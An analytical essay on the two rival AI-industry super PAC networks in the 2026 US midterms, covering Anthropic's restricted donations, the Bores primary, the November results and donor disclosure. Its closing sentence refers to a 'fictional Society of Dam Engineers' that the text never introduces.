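Leading the Future came first, in August 2025. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). The network wants light regulation and a single federal standard that would preempt state laws.

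Leading the Future's founders copied Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in the 2024 elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes Fairshake's method as building a very large fund, punishing candidates who opposed the industry and rewarding friendly ones in both parties. Leading the Future passes money to two other super PACs, Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. It gave each $10 million in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. The network also has a 501(c)(4), Build American AI.

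Two former members of Congress, Oklahoma Democrat Brad Carson and Utah Republican Chris Stewart, launched a rival network in late 2025. Its parent, Public First Action, is a 501(c)(4) and does not have to name its donors. Citation Needed's *Networks* lists three super PACs under it. Carson leads Jobs and Democracy, which spends on Democrats, and Stewart leads Defending Our Values, which spends on Republicans. The third, Public First, collects money for the other two. Having a super PAC for each party probably helps persuade voters, since a Republican is more likely to trust an advertisement from Defending Our Values than one from a group that openly supports Democrats.

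Each side says it is responding to the other. Carson and Stewart founded Public First to counter Leading the Future. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, said Leading the Future was itself a response to Anthropic's support for state AI laws (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*).

The two networks disagree less than their advertising suggests. According to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026), both support some regulation and want to protect children online. Their main dispute is over preemption, though Carson said overriding state laws would be natural if Congress passed a comprehensive federal law.

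### What Anthropic's $40 million could pay for

The group that received the first $20 million gift Anthropic announced, in February, couldn't spend the money on elections, but reporters took it for campaign money. Bloomberg Government ran the headline *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026), and Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026) reported that the company would spend it "to back U.S. political candidates". Anthropic's announcement did not say the money would go to candidates. It described support for public education and AI safeguards, but did not mention the restriction on election spending.

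The restriction became public only after the news site Transformer asked Anthropic whether the gift broke the ban on political contributions by federal contractors. Anthropic said it had barred the group from using the money to influence federal elections, according to Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections*. The contractor ban was probably a major reason, since Anthropic was selling Claude to the government. Transformer thought the confusion had helped Public First, because politicians believed the group could spend Anthropic's money on campaigns. Anthropic was more open about its second gift in July, when it wrote that neither donation could go toward electing anyone to federal, state or local office.

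The money can still pay for lobbying, policy work and issue advertisements, but issue advertisements can be hard to distinguish from campaign advertisements. Public First Action ran one that said "New Jersey needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asked viewers to call him and urge him to "stand strong for AI safeguards." The advertisement praises a politician in an election year, but it may not count as political activity under the IRS definition. Public First Action has not said whether Anthropic's money paid for it.

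Anthropic's restricted money can also let a group spend more of its other donors' money on campaigns. Lawyers usually take the limit on a 501(c)(4)'s election work to mean less than half of its spending. Suppose a group has $40 million from donors who allow election spending. It could put nearly $20 million of that into campaigns. If Anthropic adds $40 million for education, the group could put nearly all of the other donors' $40 million into campaigns. Public First Action may not have needed the higher limit, because by the end of September it had given the super PACs only about $23 million.

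### Who paid for the advertisements

That $23 million was about four-fifths of what the two party super PACs had raised. Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026) shows that about $15.4 million of the Democratic arm's $20.7 million came from Public First Action. Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026) shows that the nonprofit gave $7.9 million of the Republican arm's $8.4 million. Because of the restriction, none of this could lawfully have been Anthropic's money, so it came from donors whom the group does not name.

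Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by June 30, including $20 million in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic had given only its first $20 million by then, so other donors had supplied about $60 million. Carson told CNBC that employees of OpenAI and Google were among those donors.

The super PAC called Public First does have to name its donors. Its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), filed with the FEC, lists $3.4 million in receipts from April to June. Anthropic employees gave 93% of that, with $1 million from Amodei and about $2.15 million from five others. The contractor ban covers Anthropic but not its employees. Public First passed $3.3 million to Jobs and Democracy. The five other employees gave in June, in the two weeks or so before the New York primary, on which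 Jobs and Democracy spent most of its money.

Pho and Waldron (2026) found in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* that OpenAI's employees also gave to the side that wanted stronger regulation, unlike their president, Greg Brockman. By October, Brockman had told staff he had no plans to give Leading the Future a second $25 million and called the matter "so much of a distraction", according to Stan (2026) in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*.

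### How the money divided between the parties

By December 1, Public First's Democratic arm, Jobs and Democracy, had spent $18.49 million on independent expenditures, and Defending Our Values had spent $7.88 million. The Democratic arm's 70% share is weaker evidence that Public First favors Democrats than it appears, because $15.03 million of its spending went to one candidate, Alex Bores, in a Democratic primary.

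| Network and period | Democratic side | Republican side |
|---|---|---|
| Public First, to December 1 | $18.49 million (70%) | $7.88 million (30%) |
| Public First without Bores | $3.46 million (31%) | $7.88 million (69%) |
| Leading the Future, money supporting candidates, to July | $7.2 million (44%) | $9.3 million (56%) |

Leading the Future's row leaves out $8 million the network spent opposing Democrats, nearly all of it against Bores. Adding that sum to the money for Republicans would be as misleading as calling Public First 70% Democratic. It would make about 70% of the network's spending pro-Republican or anti-Democratic, but both figures depend mostly on the same primary, which could not change how many seats either party held.

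Excluding Bores, both networks spent more on Republicans than on Democrats, and Public First's tilt was larger. Republicans controlled the White House and Congress, so groups that wanted a federal law had a reason to court them. Company PACs give to incumbents for much the same reason.

Published totals for all AI spending vary widely. Sataua cites $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, from a tracker run by the writer Molly White. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, used Transformer's tracker to report $72.3 million three days after the election. WYSU (2026) gave $43.3 million as of July, citing the research group OpenSecrets, although Rogelberg had reported more than $50 million in June.

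Some of the variation comes from which groups a tracker includes. In South Carolina's Senate race, Gage gives both $3.2 million and $4.8 million for the money behind the Republican Darline Graham. The larger sum includes Building the Future, a super PAC that promotes data centers, and the smaller one probably doesn't. Trackers also differ in whether they report a committee's total spending or only its independent expenditures. Jobs and Democracy had spent $20.07 million in total by September 30, more than its independent expenditures had reached two months later, because the total includes overhead.

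The timing of reports also affects these totals. In July, Citation Needed showed the Public First network as having raised $9.2 million and spent $20.8 million. The gap arose because super PACs must report large advertising purchases within a day or two but report their donors much later, not because the network had spent money it didn't have.

### The Bores primary

Bores, a state assemblyman and co-author of New York's RAISE Act, ran for Congress in Manhattan. By mid-February, Leading the Future had spent $1.1 million attacking him, and Public First's Democratic arm was spending $450,000 in response, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). By the primary on June 23, Leading the Future had spent more than $8.1 million. Outside groups of all kinds spent more than $40 million, making the race the most expensive House primary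 of the cycle.

Micah Lasher won with 39% of the vote. He had been the favorite, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million to help him, so the AI money may not have decided the outcome. In his victory speech, Lasher told "the two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either of them. He then promised to pursue much the same AI regulation as Bores.

Leading the Future defeated the candidate but gained little on policy. Public First spent 57% of its money on a candidate who lost. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes Sledge's analysis.

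Kovacevich thought both networks were mainly addressing other politicians. Leading the Future wanted to show them what happens to someone who regulates AI without consulting the industry, and Public First wanted to show them that such a person would have help. This explains why the networks spent so much on one seat. It also fits CNBC's report that Leading the Future supported the final, weaker RAISE Act while opposing Bores for having pushed a stronger version.

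The primary is the clearest evidence that the networks were fighting over policy rather than for a party, but it did not help Anthropic's reputation. Lasher blamed Anthropic and OpenAI, although Anthropic's own gift could not be used for election advertisements and OpenAI said it was staying out of the midterms. Voters could hardly be expected to distinguish a company from the committees its chief executive and staff were funding.

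### Results and the Democratic wave

The Democrats won control of Congress on November 3 (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*). *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world* (Friedman, 2026) reports that they flipped at least seven Senate seats and that NBC projected they would hold at least 258 House seats. The table shows the two networks' best-known November races.

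| Network | Its Democrats | Its Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Public First | Won: Manny Rutinel (Colorado), Brian Poindexter (Ohio), Bob Brooks (Pennsylvania) | Won: Pete Ricketts (Nebraska Senate). Lost: Carlos De La Cruz and Alexandra Mealer (Texas), Rhett Marques (Alabama), Scott Singer (Florida) |
| Leading the Future | Won: Jared Moskowitz (Florida) | Lost: Darline Graham (South Carolina Senate), Aaron Flint (Montana), Laurie Buckhout (North Carolina) |

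All four Democrats won and seven of the eight Republicans lost, whichever network supported them. A candidate's party predicted the result much better than their views on AI. The networks took opposite sides in the Florida race. The network that wants lighter regulation supported Moskowitz, the Democrat, who beat Singer, whom Public First had supported with $857,426.

Ricketts, the one Republican winner, was running against an independent, Dan Osborn. Public First probably can't take much credit for that result either, because it spent about $260,000 while Fairshake spent almost $13.5 million against Osborn (White, 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*).

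Gage concludes that Public First's Democrats won and its Republicans "mostly lost". That is fair for the close races, but Gage leaves out three other Republicans whom Defending Our Values supported, Celeste Maloy, Kevin Hern and John Cowan. If all three won, only half of the group's eight Republicans lost. Gage also counts Scott Wiener, who wrote California's AI bills, among Public First's winning Democrats, although Transformer's tracker shows no Jobs and Democracy spending on his race.

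Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". The races are weak evidence for that claim, since Public First's Republicans also lost. Both networks had impressive records in the primaries, where Leading the Future's candidates had won 25 of the 26 races decided by July. White points out that crypto super PACs inflate such records by spending small sums on candidates who are certain to win. In October, Sledge found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, so AI money probably did little to decide which party would control Congress.

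Local referendums show voters' opinion of the industry more clearly, because a data center has no party label on the ballot. Voters opposed data centers in 40 of 41 local measures across ten states, almost 20 of them in Ohio. This result favored neither network in particular. Public First campaigns mainly about the dangers of advanced models, while opponents of data centers usually worry about electricity, water and land.

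Outside New York, Public First spent more on Republicans than on Democrats, but because of the wave, most of the prominent winners it backed are Democrats. A Republican who looks only at the members of Congress it helped elect could reasonably take it for a Democratic group.

### Hidden donors and self-interest

Public First Action names "Accountability and Transparency" as its leading AI policy issue, but it doesn't disclose its donors. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* called this ironic in the spring, when the nonprofit had passed at least $5.5 million to super PACs. That total roughly quadrupled by the end of September. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley who gave $500,000 openly, replied that the arrangement "seems pretty standard" and that he wanted to counteract the industry's spending.

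Cohen is right that many groups withhold their donors' names, but that doesn't answer the complaint. Public First argues that the public can't judge AI companies without knowing what they are doing, and voters have a similar problem with advertisements from donors they can't identify. A better defense would be that donors who work at AI companies might face retaliation from their employers. Public First Action declined to discuss its donors, so it is unclear whether that was the reason.

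Transformer also said that Leading the Future was more open because it disclosed all its donors. But Sledge later reported, in October, that the Leading the Future network had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, a practice that a watchdog group says broke disclosure rules. The FEC is unlikely to settle the matter soon because four of its six seats are vacant, according to Shultz (2026), in *Anthropic's Billionaire Co-Founder Completes Conservative Rebrand*.

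David Sacks accused Anthropic of self-interest over SB 53, and its critics make the same charge about chip controls. In February Anthropic answered that the policies it was funding were not for its own benefit and would bring "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less." The policies would increase scrutiny of Anthropic, but also of its competitors, some of which are less prepared for it.

Anthropic's own draft bill is harder to reconcile with its gifts. The February announcement listed among Public First Action's priorities "opposing preemption of state laws unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards". The draft that leaked in October would have preempted several state laws in exchange for safeguards that safety advocates thought too weak. Although Anthropic is Public First's largest known donor, the two could end up on opposite sides of a bill, which suggests that the group is not simply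 the company's lobbying arm.

### Anthropic's approaches to Republicans

In July, Public First Action announced a $15 million project to increase support for AI safeguards among conservatives, according to *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). Anthropic's second gift came four days later. The project is the kind of public education that Anthropic's money can legally fund, though the group hasn't said whether that money paid for it. The project also makes sense for a bipartisan group while Republicans in Congress lead the effort to preempt state laws. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, told CNBC that overriding those laws would be "the foundation of anything we do."

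Tom Brown, one of Anthropic's founders, has been giving directly to Republicans. He gave $35 to Bernie Sanders in 2016 and small sums to two Democratic congressional candidates in 2021 and 2022, but in 2026 he gave $250,000 to the Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican super PAC. *Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes* (Shultz, 2026) also reports a $5,300 donation to Marsha Blackburn's campaign for governor of Tennessee.

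Brown has also represented Anthropic at the White House, and Shultz considers the change a "conveniently timed rebrand", made while the company was trying to repair its relations with the Trump administration. Brown may really have changed parties. Supporting Blackburn also fits Anthropic's policy, because she had opposed the attempt in Congress to block state AI laws. But the Senate Leadership Fund exists to elect Republicans, including those who want to block such laws, so that gift is partisan. Founders' partisan gifts to different parties do not make their organization nonpartisan.

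Anthropic set up an ordinary company PAC in April and plans for it to give to candidates of both parties, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). The company is also preparing for the 2028 presidential election. *Anthropic is launching a 'presidential engagement' effort* (Forlini, 2026) describes a job listing for someone who would brief presidential candidates of both parties on AI "on equal terms" and run Anthropic's political funding.

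Bruce Freed of the Center for Political Accountability, which monitors corporate political spending, told Forlini that he had never seen a company set up such a formal program. He saw it as an attempt to shape or hold off regulation. Freed may be right about the motive, although Anthropic has asked for regulation more often than it has resisted it. Anthropic's promise of equal terms is easy to check if the company publishes which campaigns it offered to brief and what it told them. Putting one person in charge of both the briefings and the political money is a mistake, because candidates may reasonably suspect that the company's view of their AI policies will affect its donations.

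### Whether AI regulation divides voters by party

AI regulation seems to divide voters by party less sharply than it divides politicians, though the evidence is mostly indirect. Anthropic's February announcement cited a poll in which 69% of Americans said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. It gave no breakdown by party, but a majority that large limits how partisan the answer can be. Suppose half the public leans Democratic and half leans Republican. Even if every Democrat agreed, 38% of Republicans would have to agree as well. If 85% of Democrats agreed, a slight majority of Republicans would have to.

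Other polls have found similar views. In an NBC News poll in March, 57% of voters said AI's risks outweighed its benefits. Transformer writes that polls consistently find demand for more safeguards among "Americans of all stripes". The votes against data centers also suggest that Democrats aren't the only ones who dislike the industry.

Agreement of this kind may not last, because most voters have not had to choose between AI and something they care about more. Rogelberg cites research by the polling firm Blue Rose that ranked AI 29th in importance among 39 issues. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that 56% of voters in November's exit poll called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, but more said so about the cost of living, corruption and the Iran war. People often adopt their party's position on issues they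 care less about. If Democrats in the new Congress champion AI regulation and President Trump campaigns against it, Republican voters who now want stricter rules may change their minds, much as the fictional Society of Dam Engineers lost Republican trust after a Democrat adopted its proposal.
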